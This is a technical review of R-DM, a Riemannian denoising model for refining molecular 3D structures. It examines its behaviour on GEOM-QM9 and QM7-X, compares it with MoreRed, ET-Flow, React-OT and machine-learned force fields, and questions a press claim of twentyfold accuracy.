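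But R-DM* was still trained on noise more than three times as strong as a typical MMFF error. The second stage changed both the kind of noise and its range, so comparing R-DM* with R-DM cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

### Would less Euclidean noise be enough?

There is a physical reason to doubt it. MMFF structures differ from DFT structures mainly in bond angles and in twists about bonds, and Euclidean noise produces little twisting unless it also distorts the bonds heavily. Suppose the noise shifts every atom by about 0.1 Å along each axis. The three hydrogens of a methyl group then move independently, and most of their movement stretches and bends bonds. The group as a whole typically turns by only about 3°. Turning it by about 20° would take noise of about 0.6 Å along each axis, which typically changes the length of a carbon-hydrogen bond, normally 1.1 Å, by nearly 0.9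 Å.

Euclidean noise rarely rotates a methyl group by 20° while keeping it intact, because weak noise barely moves the group and strong noise destroys it. Such rotations are a common error in starting structures. Riemannian noise produces them easily, so a network trained on it should be better at correcting them.

The tests on the two kinds of starting structure fit this account. R-DM's median RMSD is almost the same for Riemannian noise, which it was trained on, and for MMFF errors, which it was not. E-DM does badly on both, with medians of 0.109 Å from the noisy structures and 0.091 Å from MMFF. On QM9, Woo and colleagues compare the two models only on these two kinds of structure. Testing E-DM on small amounts of Euclidean noise would help explain its errors. If it removed that noise accurately, its trouble with MMFF structures would have to come from the kind of distortion; otherwise,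 its training range or small network would be the more likely cause.

The evidence therefore suggests that the shape of the noise matters, but it does not establish how much of the 4.6-fold improvement in energy error this explains. It also does not show that the noise has to come from a Riemannian metric. A program could instead rotate parts of a molecule about their bonds by random angles and then shift the atoms slightly. This would produce large twists and keep the bonds nearly intact without solving a geodesic equation. If a model trained on this noise matched R-DM, it would mean that realistic distortions are what help, and that the metric is just one way to generate them.

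## Does it work when the starting structure is poor?

R-DM works well on structures that are strained all over, such as the raw output of a rule-based generator. It can't correct a structure that starts in the wrong energy basin, and it sometimes fails completely when atoms are far too close together.

### The nearest valley

Formic acid has two conformers. The hydrogen of its O–H group points either to the same side as the other oxygen or to the opposite side, and the second arrangement is about 4 kcal/mol higher in energy. Converting one to the other requires rotating the O–H group by 180° over a barrier of roughly 12 kcal/mol.

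R-DM should turn a rough structure of the higher-energy conformer into an accurate structure of that same conformer, which is still 4 kcal/mol above the other one. It should likewise keep a bent butane molecule in its bent shape.

KAIST's announcement, carried by AlphaGalileo, makes a more ambitious claim, that R-DM navigates the energy landscape "to find the most stable state". For formic acid, that would mean generating both conformers, correcting each and comparing their energies. R-DM does only the correction. For a molecule with hundreds of conformers, generating them all is often the hard part.

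Woo and colleagues write in their supplement that R-DM optimizes structures within the potential well of a given conformation. They leave the search for conformers to other programs.

### The test on GEOM-QM9

In the main test on QM9, the starting structures came from the reference structures. In a second test, on the GEOM-QM9 dataset, Woo and colleagues generated the starting structures with programs that need only a molecule's atoms and bonds, so a starting structure could be in the wrong basin.

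GEOM-QM9 lists many conformers for each of its small molecules. *Energy-Guided Generative Modeling for Low-Energy Molecular Structure Discovery* (2025) explains that the dataset's makers found them with CREST, which explores a molecule's low-energy shapes by simulation and calculates their energies with GFN2-xTB, a fast approximate method. Woo and colleagues trained a version of R-DM on 200,000 of these conformers, five from each of 40,000 molecules. They kept the settings from QM9, but stored one noisy version of each conformer, instead of three, for the second stage of training.

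The test set had 200 other molecules, each with tens to hundreds of reference conformers. For each molecule, Woo and colleagues generated twice as many structures as there were references. They took the starting structures from four sources:

- **ETKDG**, the rule-based generator in RDKit. It picks random but plausible distances between atoms and then adjusts the twists about bonds to match those found in crystals.
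- **ETKDG+MMFF**, the same structures after relaxation with the force field.
- **ConfGF**, a neural network from 2021 that learns how to change the distances between atoms so that a structure becomes more probable.
- **GeoDiff**, the diffusion model from 2022 that starts from random atomic positions.

### Coverage and matching

A program can miss some reference conformers and also generate structures that match none of them, so comparing the two sets takes two measures. Coverage recall is the share of reference conformers that have at least one generated structure within a chosen RMSD, δ. Coverage precision is the share of generated structures that have at least one reference conformer within δ. Suppose a molecule has four reference conformers and a program generates eight structures. If six are within δ of the first conformer, one is within δ of the second and one is not within δ of any,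 then recall is 2/4 = 50% and precision is 7/8 = 87.5%.

Matching uses the distances themselves instead of a threshold. For recall, it is

MAT-R = (1/|S_ref|) · Σ min RMSD(x, x̂),

where the sum runs over the reference conformers x, the minimum is over the generated structures x̂, and |S_ref| is the number of reference conformers. Swapping the two sets gives the precision version, MAT-P. Lower is better.

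All four measures leave out hydrogen atoms, as is usual in this field, so the two conformers of formic acid would come out as practically identical even though their energies differ by 4 kcal/mol.

Earlier studies mostly used a threshold of 0.5 Å for small molecules. Woo and colleagues prefer 0.25 Å because a fair number of reference conformers are only about 0.5 Å apart, so one structure can match two of them at that threshold. They also found that in some cases correction brought the structures closer to the references on average, but coverage fell at 0.5 Å and rose at 0.25 Å.

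The looser threshold also leaves little room for improvement. At 0.5 Å, RDKit already finds every reference conformer for at least half of the GEOM-QM9 test molecules in *Efficient Molecular Conformer Generation with SO(3)-Averaged Flow Matching and Reflow* (2025). Xu and Gao (2025) lowered the threshold to 0.05 Å for the same reason in *Flow-Matching Based Refiner for Molecular Conformer Generation*.

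### What R-DM adds to each generator

The table gives mean coverage at 0.25 Å before and after correction with R-DM.

| Starting structures | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETKDG | 49.7% | 68.9% | 60.7% | 86.1% |
| ETKDG+MMFF | 61.7% | 66.0% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| ConfGF | 52.6% | 70.6% | 21.7% | 35.3% |
| GeoDiff | 67.3% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 39.0% |

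Every number improves, but by very different amounts. ETKDG gains the most because many of its structures are in the right basin but strained. But at 0.5 Å, its recall rises only from 84.0% to 87.2%, and GeoDiff's stays at about 90.5%. This is as expected of a local method, which can bring a roughly correct structure within 0.25 Å of its conformer but usually can't recover a conformer that the generator missed.

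MMFF alone raises the precision of ETKDG structures about as much as R-DM does, but R-DM gives smaller distances. The median MAT-P is 0.120 Å after MMFF, 0.089 Å after R-DM and 0.062 Å after both.

Precision remains low for ConfGF and GeoDiff even after correction, with about 65% of ConfGF's structures and 61% of GeoDiff's matching no reference conformer. Most of these unmatched structures are probably in basins that the reference set doesn't contain. In the first version of their paper, Woo and colleagues also relaxed GeoDiff's structures with MMFF, and precision rose only from 35.9% to 38.4%, so strain isn't the main cause. ETKDG structures reach 85.8% after the same relaxation, so the force field's own errors can't explain the low precision either.

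Some of them may be real minima that are too high in energy for the reference set. Others probably have the wrong handedness. ConfGF and GeoDiff describe a structure by the distances between its atoms, which are the same in a molecule and its mirror image, so these models can easily produce the wrong one. In *Curvature-Aware Flow Matching for Molecular Structure Generation*, Darouich, Geisler and colleagues (2026) correct for handedness when they test generators on GEOM-QM9. R-DM can't correct the handedness itself, because turning a left-handed carbon centre into a right-handed one usually requires breaking a bond.

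### The energy of whole sets

Woo and colleagues also compared energies for 30 of the test molecules. They generated 50 structures of each, calculated their energies with DFT, and compared the average and lowest energies with those of the reference set. The table shows the errors in kcal/mol.

| Starting structures | Average energy: mean error before | Average energy: mean error after | Average energy: median error after | Lowest energy: mean error after | Lowest energy: median error after |
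|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETKDG | 21.3 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| ETKDG+MMFF | 6.2 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| ConfGF | 38.5 | 1.92 | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0.41 |
| GeoDiff | 5.4 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.35 |

These are large improvements, and the predicted electronic properties improved too. For ETKDG, the mean error in the average gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels fell from 0.37 to 0.10 electronvolts.

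But none of the four corrected sets has a mean error in average energy as low as 1 kcal/mol, the standard Woo and colleagues used on QM9. By median error, only ETKDG clearly reaches 1 kcal/mol, since GeoDiff's 1.00 is rounded from 1.004. Their description of R-DM with ETKDG as "approaching" chemical accuracy is fair. For the lowest energy, both ETKDG sets have mean errors below 1 kcal/mol, and all four sets have median errors below it.

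Missing conformers alone can cause errors of this size. If a reference set contained one copy of each formic acid conformer, its average energy would be 2 kcal/mol above the minimum. Fifty perfect copies of the more stable conformer would average zero, which is an error of 2 kcal/mol.

### Why relaxing with MMFF first can hurt

R-DM predicts the average energy less accurately when it starts from ETKDG structures optimized with MMFF, even though MMFF brings them much closer to the references. The median error is 1.61 kcal/mol, compared with 0.50 from the unoptimized ETKDG structures.

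The coverage figures for the same 30 molecules suggest why. The corrected ETKDG structures cover 80.6% of the reference conformers at 0.25 Å without the MMFF step and 74.6% with it, while precision rises from 84.1% to 86.1%. The individual structures are at least as good after the MMFF step, but the set is less complete.

As on QM9, relaxation with MMFF probably moves some conformers into a neighbouring basin that already contains other structures. R-DM starts from the merged set and cannot separate them again. If the lost conformers are mostly high in energy, the average is too low.

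The errors before R-DM fit this account. For ETKDG+MMFF structures, the median error of the lowest energy is 4.5 kcal/mol, mostly because MMFF strains the structures by putting atoms in slightly wrong places. If that strain raised every structure's energy by the same amount, the average energy would also be about 4.5 kcal/mol too high, but its median error is only 2.5 kcal/mol. Missing high-energy conformers would explain the 2 kcal/mol difference, because their absence lowers the average and partly cancels the strain. R-DM removes the strain but leaves the mix of conformers unchanged, and an error of 1.6 kcal/mol remains. This argument is rough because the medians may come from different molecules.

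For someone who needs only the most stable conformer, the MMFF step does little harm. The median error of the lowest energy is 0.16 kcal/mol with it and 0.20 without. The mean error is lower without it, but with only 30 molecules, a single error of 10 kcal/mol shifts the mean by a third of a kcal/mol.

### When a correction diverges

For a few starting structures, R-DM's corrections grew without limit and the atoms flew apart. The supplement to *Riemannian Denoising Score Matching for Molecular Structure Optimization with Chemical Accuracy* shows five of these structures: two from ConfGF, one from GeoDiff and two from ETKDG. They have extremely short bonds or are partly collapsed.

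Woo and colleagues left the affected averages out of their tables. On the 200 molecules, the mean of MAT-P is missing for ETKDG, and both the mean and the median are missing for ConfGF. Far fewer than half of the runs need to fail for the median to become unusable, because MAT-P averages over all the structures of a molecule, and one structure with an enormous RMSD spoils that molecule's score. If a program generates 200 structures per molecule and one in 300 diverges, about half the molecules have at least one failure.

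Coverage hides these failures because it counts a diverged structure as a single miss, however far its atoms have moved. The energy errors probably hide them too. For the 30 molecules in the energy test, the mean MAT-P is missing for ConfGF and GeoDiff, which suggests that some of their structures diverged there as well. Yet their errors in average energy are only 1.9 and 1.8 kcal/mol. A single diverged structure would have made those errors much larger, so Woo and colleagues presumably excluded such structures. The ETKDG result of 1.25 kcal/mol doesn't have this problem, since its mean MAT-P is in the table.

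Correction also lowered ConfGF's mean recall at 0.25 Å on these 30 molecules, from 72.7% to 62.0%, although recall rose on the larger test set. Woo and colleagues don't discuss this drop. Their statement that R-DM improved all types of starting structures holds for the 200 molecules but not for every measure on the 30.

The narrow range of noise in training explains the divergence. Woo and colleagues point out that such structures were rare in training and that the network predicts very large corrections for them. In the second stage of training on QM9, a typical noisy structure was about 0.13 away from the clean one in q-coordinates, counting all pairs of atoms together. Squeezing a single carbon-carbon bond to half its length changes q for that pair from 1.01 to 2.36, which alone puts the structure about ten times as far away as a typical training example. The network has learned almost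 nothing about structures this distorted, so if a wrong correction distorts them further, the next correction is likely to be worse.

Relaxing the structures with MMFF first seems to prevent the problem. No averages are missing for ETKDG+MMFF in either test, presumably because a force field strongly repels atoms that are too close. Relaxation also loses some conformers, so chemists have to weigh that loss against safer runs.

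Another remedy would be to train on stronger noise, as Xu and Gao did. Their model also corrects structures from other generators, but they trained it with random shifts of about 1 Å along each axis, well above those generators' usual errors. It still moves nearly correct structures only slightly, which helps keep them in their basins. For the generator DMT, it raised median precision on GEOM-QM9 from 75% to 98% at the strict threshold of 0.05 Å.

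Xu and Gao also counted how many structures got worse, which Woo and colleagues did not do. On larger, drug-like molecules from the generator ET-Flow, 35% of structures moved more than 0.05 Å closer to a reference and 6% moved more than 0.05 Å farther away. But these starting structures were already good, so the result doesn't show that stronger noise would have repaired the collapsed ones.

### How others test conformers by energy

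More recent work measures energy in ways that separate the effects R-DM's test mixes together. Darouich and colleagues also used GEOM-QM9, but their test differs in almost every detail:

| | Woo and colleagues | Darouich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test molecules | 30 | 1,000 |
| Method for energies | DFT | GFN2-xTB, as for the reference conformers |
| Averaging | Every structure counts equally | Low-energy structures count more |
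| Relaxation before comparison | None after R-DM | Results both without and with relaxation |
| Check that structures are minima | None | Forces and curvature of the energy surface |

Darouich and colleagues report mean errors in the average energy of 0.64 kcal/mol for ET-Flow, 0.33 for ET-Flow with additional training on the curvature of the energy surface, and 0.27 for a model called DiTMC, all without relaxation. These are lower than any of R-DM's figures, but the tests differ too much to rank the models. Darouich and colleagues weight each conformer by how often it would occur at room temperature. A structure 2 kcal/mol above the lowest-energy one gets only about 3% of that structure's weight, and a collapsed structure gets practically none. Bad structures that would greatly distort an equal-weight average therefore have little effect on theirs, so the R-DM test is stricter in this respect.

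Comparing R-DM's energies before and after relaxation would show how much of the 1.25 kcal/mol error is the model's own and how much comes from conformers that ETKDG missed. Relaxation removes the errors of individual structures, so the remaining error comes mainly from the mix of conformers. For ET-Flow, relaxation reduced the mean error from 0.64 to 0.23 kcal/mol, which means that most of the original error came from slightly misplaced atoms.

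Darouich and colleagues also checked whether the generated structures were true energy minima. On average, 89% of ET-Flow's structures for a molecule passed, compared with 96% of the reference conformers. Woo and colleagues haven't published this check for R-DM, although it would directly test whether the model reaches an energy minimum.

In *AtomSteer* (2026), a test on drug-like molecules, a conformer must pass twelve checks, including those for bond lengths, clashes between atoms and internal energy. A structure that R-DM had broken apart would count as a failure in such a test, instead of being left blank in a table.

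## Had other generative models already reached this accuracy?

At least one other generative model had already reached this accuracy. MoreRed, a 2024 denoising model that works in ordinary Cartesian space, has a median energy error of 0.269 kcal/mol, compared with 0.277 for R-DM on the same test. Woo and colleagues report both numbers in the paper that KAIST announced.

The R-DM researchers also changed their account of earlier work between versions of their paper. In November 2024 they wrote that existing denoising methods had not yet reached chemical accuracy. In January 2026 they wrote that the latest methods had done so on several test sets, citing ET-Flow, React-OT and MoreRed. All three models predate the November 2024 version, so the change corrects an omission. KAIST made its claim about existing AI models after this correction.

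### Three models, three tasks

*ET-Flow* (Hassan, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) generates conformers. *Optimal Transport for Generating Transition States in Chemical Reactions* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces React-OT, which predicts the structure at the top of a reaction's energy barrier. Only MoreRed performs the same task as R-DM.

| Model | Starts from | Predicts | Energy test | Energy error |
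|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-Flow | Atoms and bonds | A set of conformers | 100 drug-like molecules | Median 0.18 kcal/mol, after relaxation |
| React-OT | Structures of the starting molecules and products | The transition state | 1,073 reactions | Median 1.06 kcal/mol, or 0.74 with extra training data |
| MoreRed | A distorted structure | The nearby stable structure | 100 structures | Mostly less than 1 kcal/mol above the reference |

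ET-Flow's 0.18 kcal/mol and R-DM's 0.177 on QM9 measure different things, although the values are nearly equal. Hassan and colleagues tested ET-Flow on 100 molecules from GEOM-DRUGS, whose molecules have 44 atoms on average. They generated up to 32 conformers of each molecule and relaxed them with GFN2-xTB. They then compared the average energy of each set with that of the reference set, giving low-energy conformers more weight. Because the conformers were relaxed first, the remaining error comes mainly from missing or extra conformers.

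Every method in that test has a median error below 0.7 kcal/mol, including GeoDiff with 0.31 and the rule-based program OMEGA with 0.68. Without relaxation, GeoDiff's sets had a median error of 2.5 kcal/mol in Woo and colleagues' test on smaller molecules, so the figure of 0.18 doesn't show that ET-Flow's structures are chemically accurate as generated. ET-Flow's unrelaxed conformers had a mean error of 0.64 kcal/mol in Darouich and colleagues' later test on GEOM-QM9, which is better evidence.

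The structures themselves allow a closer comparison, because Woo et al. and Hassan et al. both tested on GEOM-QM9 and generated twice as many conformers as there were references. Their test molecules and training data differ, but both tests include GeoDiff, which can serve as a common baseline. The table gives the matching distances in ångströms, mean first and median second.

| Model and test | Recall | Precision |
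|---|---|---|
| GeoDiff, in Woo and colleagues' test | 0.207 / 0.201 | 0.434 / 0.428 |
| R-DM from ETKDG+MMFF structures, same test | 0.219 / 0.193 | 0.089 / 0.062 |
| GeoDiff, in Hassan and colleagues' test | 0.297 / 0.229 | 1.524 / 0.510 |
| ET-Flow, same test | 0.073 / 0.047 | 0.098 / 0.039 |

GeoDiff does worse in Hassan and colleagues' test, so that test is probably not the easier one. ET-Flow still has about the same precision as R-DM and much better recall; R-DM's best mean recall distance from any starting point is 0.184 Å. ET-Flow's lead counts against any claim that R-DM was the most accurate AI method for predicting a molecule's conformers. If a chiral centre comes out left-handed instead of right-handed, ET-Flow corrects it by reflecting the whole structure.

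React-OT needs the structures of a reaction's reactants and products. It aligns them, places each atom halfway between its two positions, then moves the atoms by flow matching, without random noise. Duan and colleagues trained it on 9,000 reactions of small organic molecules and tested it on 1,073 others. The median RMSD was 0.053 Å, and each prediction took about 0.4 seconds.

Whether that is chemical accuracy depends on the definition. Duan and colleagues set the limit at 1.58 kcal/mol, the error in a barrier that changes the reaction rate tenfold at 70 °C, and 64% of the predictions meet it. The median error of 1.06 kcal/mol is just above the usual limit of 1 kcal/mol. Pretraining on about 760,000 reactions calculated with GFN2-xTB lowers the median to 0.74, but the mean is still 2.86. React-OT is therefore not chemically accurate by the mean, the measure Woo and colleagues use for their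 own claim on QM9. It is still far more accurate than TSDiff, the KAIST group's earlier model for transition states, which has a median error of 6.4 kcal/mol in Duan and colleagues' table. TSDiff had the harder task, since it starts from a flat diagram.

Duan and colleagues also encountered the problem that R-DM's metric addresses. React-OT's RMSD stopped improving after six evaluations of the network, but its barrier heights took 50 to level off. Structures from six and from 200 evaluations mostly differed by less than 0.01 Å, yet in more than 80% of reactions their barriers differed by over 0.1 kcal/mol. Duan and colleagues argue that transition states contain strained bonds, so tiny movements in some directions change the energy sharply, and that their network does not capture these differences between directions.

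### How MoreRed estimates the noise

MoreRed is a diffusion model with one addition. In training, a program makes a noisy structure xₜ from a stable one, x₀, by

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise and āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. A distorted molecule comes without a t, so Kahouli and colleagues also train a network to estimate t from the structure alone.

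A single random number gives little information about the spread of the distribution it came from, but a molecule with 14 atoms supplies 42 random numbers at once. If each of D coordinates receives noise with standard deviation σ, the total displacement has a length of about

r ≈ σ · √D,

and typically deviates from this value by a fraction 1/√(2D). For 42 coordinates that is about 11%, so the length of the displacement nearly determines σ. The network must still work out where the stable structure lies, which becomes harder when strong noise makes different molecules look alike. Its estimates are therefore best for slight distortions.

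Kahouli and colleagues tested three versions:

- **MoreRed-ITP** estimates t once, at the start, and then counts down one step at a time.
- **MoreRed-AS** estimates t again before every step, with separate networks for t and the noise.
- **MoreRed-JT** also estimates t before every step, but uses one network with two outputs.

With a fixed countdown, small errors accumulate, and the run can end while the structure is still noisy. The other two versions can skip ahead when a structure improves quickly or go back when it gets worse. They stop when the estimated t reaches zero or after 1,000 steps. On nearly 20,000 distorted structures, the median RMSD was 0.12 Å for ITP, 0.06 Å for JT and 0.05 Å for AS.

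The versions ranked differently by energy than by RMSD. Kahouli and colleagues calculated DFT energies for 100 test structures and found that AS, which had the lowest RMSD, had higher energies than expected because it placed atoms slightly too close together. This error barely affects RMSD but raises the energy considerably. For ITP and JT, most structures were less than 1 kcal/mol above the reference. Kahouli and colleagues recommend JT as the best compromise, and Woo and colleagues used it for their comparison.

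### The comparison on QM7-X

QM7-X contains about 42,000 stable structures with at most seven atoms other than hydrogen, including sulphur and chlorine, which QM9 lacks. It also has 100 distorted versions of each, made by displacing the atoms along the molecule's natural vibrations. Woo and colleagues tested on 6,810 of these distorted structures. They used Kahouli and colleagues' division of the data, which keeps conformers and related isomers of the training molecules out of the test set, so in that respect the test is stricter than the one on QM9. They also widened R-DM's network to give it about as many parameters as MoreRed-JT.

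The table gives medians only, because some runs failed to converge.

| Structures | RMSD | Mean distance error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted (start) | 0.341 Å | 0.156 Å | 51.8 kcal/mol |
| E-DM | 0.122 Å | 0.032 Å | 0.610 kcal/mol |
| R-DM | 0.046 Å | 0.012 Å | 0.277 kcal/mol |
| MoreRed-JT | 0.050 Å | 0.017 Å | 0.269 kcal/mol |
| R-DM, starting from MoreRed-JT's output | 0.034 Å | 0.010 Å | 0.150 kcal/mol |

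R-DM is slightly more accurate than MoreRed by RMSD and slightly less accurate by energy, but the energy gap is far too small to rank the models. The reference structures are energy minima under one method, while the energies are computed with another, and Kahouli and colleagues found that the forces remaining on these structures are typically more than 5 kcal/mol per ångström. With forces that large, moving an atom by 0.01 Å can change the energy by 0.05 kcal/mol, six times the difference between the two models' medians.

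This result is hard to reconcile with the claim of "20 times the accuracy of existing AI models". The before-and-after calculation that gives a factor of 24 on QM9 would give factors of 187 for R-DM and 193 for MoreRed on QM7-X.

R-DM's lead over E-DM is also smaller here. Its median energy error is 2.2 times lower than E-DM's, compared with 4.6 times lower on QM9, and E-DM's error is again well within 1 kcal/mol.

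R-DM uses the list of bonds, while MoreRed gets only the atoms' elements and positions. On QM9 the bonds improved R-DM's RMSD only slightly, but they could help more when the starting structure is badly distorted. Without a run of R-DM that omits them, it is unclear how much they contributed on QM7-X.

The medians also don't show a difference in how the models' errors are distributed. Woo and colleagues report that R-DM's lower-quartile energy error, the value that a quarter of its structures fall below, is about half of MoreRed's. R-DM is therefore better at producing very accurate structures, but that advantage is gone by the median.

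### Twists in flat groups

Woo and colleagues attribute R-DM's smaller improvement in energy to torsion angles near 0° and 180°. The energy can be very sensitive to changes in these angles, but the metric gives them too little weight.

The reason is geometric. In a chain of four atoms, the distance d between the two ends depends on the torsion angle φ about the middle bond as

d² = c − k · cos φ,

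where c and k depend only on the bond lengths and the other angles. The slope is

dd/dφ = k · sin φ / (2d),

which is zero at 0° and 180°. A small twist away from a flat arrangement therefore leaves the distance almost unchanged, and R-DM's metric depends on nothing but distances.

In trans-2-butene, four carbons form a flat chain with a double bond in the middle and the end carbons on opposite sides, at a torsion angle of 180°. With typical bond lengths and angles, a 10° twist from there changes the distance between the end carbons by only 0.006 Å, compared with 0.075 Å for the same twist starting at 90°. But double bonds strongly resist twisting. With a barrier of about 60 kcal/mol, the 10° twist from the flat form raises the energy by about 1.8 kcal/mol, well over the limit for chemical accuracy.

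Underweighting a twist does little harm in ethane but is serious around a double bond. The same problem affects entire flat molecules. Nine of benzene's 30 independent shape changes move atoms out of the plane, and all nine have zero length under the metric when the molecule is exactly flat. When it is nearly flat, the training loss hardly penalizes wrong corrections in these directions.

This probably matters less on QM9 because MMFF has terms that keep such groups flat, so MMFF structures seldom contain the error, but the vibrations used for QM7-X do bend and twist them. Woo and colleagues mention refining the metric as future work. One option would be to add coordinates that respond directly to such twists, such as an atom's height above the plane of its neighbours.

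### R-DM as a second step after MoreRed

R-DM produced its best result on QM7-X when it started from MoreRed's output. The median energy error was then 0.150 kcal/mol, 44% lower than with MoreRed alone and 46% lower than with R-DM alone.

One likely reason is that Kahouli and colleagues trained MoreRed on everything from slight distortions to pure noise, while Woo and colleagues trained R-DM only on small distortions, with a median RMSD of 0.185 Å on QM9. Woo and colleagues appear to have kept the same noise settings for QM7-X. If so, many of the QM7-X structures, which have a median RMSD of 0.341 Å, would be more distorted than anything in R-DM's second stage of training. MoreRed brings them to about 0.05 Å, well within the range R-DM was trained on.

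R-DM's weakness with flat groups suggests another reason. MoreRed measures errors in ångströms and treats all directions equally, so it can flatten a twisted double bond that R-DM would handle poorly. R-DM can then correct the bond lengths and angles, where its metric is most useful.

The combined run also used more computation than either model alone. Woo and colleagues do not compare it with a second pass of R-DM over its own output, which would show whether further steps are enough to produce the same improvement. They also do not run E-DM on MoreRed's structures. If E-DM improved them just as much, the gain would come from adding a second model, regardless of its geometry.

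### Other ways to lower the energy

Zhang, Bi and Song (2025) also seek low-energy structures in *VEDA*, but their model generates whole molecules, including the elements and, in one version, the bonds. These new molecules have no reference structures, so the researchers relax each one with GFN2-xTB and record how much its energy changes. The median change is 1.72 kcal/mol, compared with 32.3 for SemlaFlow, an earlier model whose network VEDA adopts. This roughly nineteenfold improvement is over another AI model, the kind of comparison KAIST's announcement implies for R-DM. But 1.72 kcal/mol is still outside the usual limit for chemical accuracy, and the task differs too much from R-DM's to rank the two models.

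VEDA has no energy-based metric. Zhang and colleagues add ordinary Gaussian noise to the atomic positions, up to levels at which the atoms are far apart. When the model generates a molecule, each step first raises the noise level from t to (1 + γ)t, where γ is positive, and then removes more noise than it added. They compare this to annealing, in which a material cools slowly enough to settle into a low-energy state. The extra noise can carry a structure out of a shallow energy minimum. R-DM's deterministic steps are meant to keep a structure in its basin instead.

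For VEDA, Zhang and colleagues stayed in ordinary space but changed the noise schedule, the sampling and the way the network's output enters the correction, and the energies fell sharply. A better-tuned Euclidean model than E-DM might therefore have come closer to R-DM on QM9.

The quotient-space models of Xu and colleagues remove the need for the network to learn rigid movements. They use an extra term at each step to keep the distribution of generated structures correct. A protein model with 60 million parameters that used this method outperformed one with 200 million.

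R-DM's loss also ignores rigid movements, but this can explain little of its advantage on QM9, because changing the loss alone barely lowered the RMSD there.

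## How does it compare with machine-learned force fields?

Nobody appears to have tested R-DM and a machine-learned force field (MLFF) on the same molecules. MLFFs are the other main kind of AI model for structure optimization, and they can do several things that R-DM can't, such as compare the energies of two conformers. The closest evidence is a test of an MLFF against MoreRed, the denoising model that roughly tied with R-DM on QM7-X. MoreRed's structures were closer to the reference structures, but the MLFF's had lower energies.

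### Learning the forces

An MLFF replaces the quantum-chemical calculation in the optimization loop and leaves the rest of the loop as it was. Its input is a structure, and its output is an energy and a force on each atom. Many MLFFs first predict an energy Eᵢ for each atom from its surroundings, add these up, and take the slope of the total:

E = Σ Eᵢ, F = −∇E.

The training data are structures, many of them distorted, for which someone has calculated the energy and forces with DFT. As Hessmann, Kahouli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Pseudo-Force Fields for Molecular Generation*, write it, training usually minimizes the average of

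λ_E · (E − Ê)² + λ_F · ‖F − F̂‖²,

where the hats mark the network's predictions and the two λ set how much energies and forces count. Forces carry most of the information. One calculation on ethanol gives a single energy but 27 force components, three for each of its nine atoms.

An ordinary optimizer then follows the predicted forces until they are small enough. *A Benchmark for Quantum Chemistry Relaxations via Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) stops the optimizer when the largest force falls below 0.05 electronvolts per ångström (about 1.15 kcal/mol per ångström), or after 500 steps. That force limit allows an error of only 0.002 Å along a bond with a stiffness of 600 kcal/mol per square ångström, but 0.23 Å along a soft direction with a stiffness of 5, where the energy is still only 0.13 kcal/mol too high.

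The two kinds of model differ at almost every step:

| | MLFF | R-DM |
|---|---|---|
| Training structures | Stable and distorted ones | Stable ones, which a program then distorts |
| Quantum-chemical labels | Energies and forces | None |
| Output | An energy and a force on each atom | A correction for each atom |
| End of a run | When the forces are small enough | After a set number of steps |
| Comparing conformers | Yes, by predicted energy | No |
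| Molecular dynamics | Yes | No |
| Transition states | Yes, if the training data cover them | No |

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move over time, so it needs forces of the right strength at every structure. R-DM's corrections point towards a minimum, but their size is a distance, not a force, so a simulation based on them would get the vibrations wrong. R-DM is also unsuited to finding transition states, where the forces vanish as they do at a minimum, because it is trained to move every structure towards a minimum. *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026) uses five freely available MLFFs to find reaction paths and refine guesses for the transition state.

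R-DM's fixed number of steps makes its running time predictable but does not show when a run has failed. With an MLFF, a large remaining force is a sign of failure. The size of R-DM's last correction could serve the same purpose, but Woo and colleagues set no stopping criterion of this kind.

### How much data does R-DM save?

Woo and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. They say MLFFs imitate physical forces and so suit dynamics, while R-DM uses geometry to optimize structures with less data. R-DM does save data, but less than it appears from the number of training structures alone.

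An MLFF trained on all of QM7-X uses about 100 times as many structures as a denoising model, which needs only the 42,000 stable ones. But every stable structure is itself the result of an optimization. At the average of 9.1 rounds of DFT in Woo and colleagues' test on QM9, 42,000 minima would take about 380,000 DFT calculations. The MLFF would need these plus another 4.2 million for the distorted structures, which is 12 times as many, not 100. (The makers of QM7-X spent less on the minima, because they found them with the faster DFTB3.)

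Even the factor of 12 applies only if nobody uses the intermediate structures. Each round of an optimization produces an energy and a set of forces, so the optimizations behind R-DM's 100,000 training molecules would have produced roughly 900,000 labelled structures as a by-product. An MLFF can train on such data, as the models in *A Benchmark for Quantum Chemistry Relaxations* do. The benchmark also shows a drawback, which is that structures from the end of an optimization have small forces that a model has to predict very accurately to be useful.

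R-DM has a clearer advantage when a dataset contains only the final structures. An MLFF can't learn forces from those, and recalculating the forces would take a lot of computing.

A chemist who wants to optimize a molecule, though, can use a published MLFF without computing any more training data. The saving matters most to someone who needs structures at a level of theory for which no good MLFF exists.

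### MoreRed against three kinds of forces

In *Molecular relaxation by reverse diffusion with time step prediction*, Kahouli and colleagues compared MoreRed with an MLFF, MMFF94 (a version of the classical force field MMFF) and the fast approximate method GFN2-xTB. The MLFF and MoreRed both used a type of neural network called PaiNN. The researchers trained the MLFF on QM7-X's distorted structures with their DFT energies and forces, and MoreRed only on the stable structures.

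For each of 6,504 stable test structures, the researchers picked the closest, a middle one and the most distant of the 100 distorted versions. They then divided the RMSD after relaxation by the RMSD before it. They counted a ratio above 1 as a failure, because it means the structure ended up farther from the reference than it started.

MoreRed had the lowest ratios and the fewest failures. The MLFF and GFN2-xTB had median ratios close to 0.4 and failed on more than 20% of the structures, and MMFF94 failed on more than 40%. With random Gaussian noise instead of QM7-X's distortions, the MLFF failed on almost 90% and MMFF94 on 99.6%. MoreRed also failed more often, but its median ratio improved.

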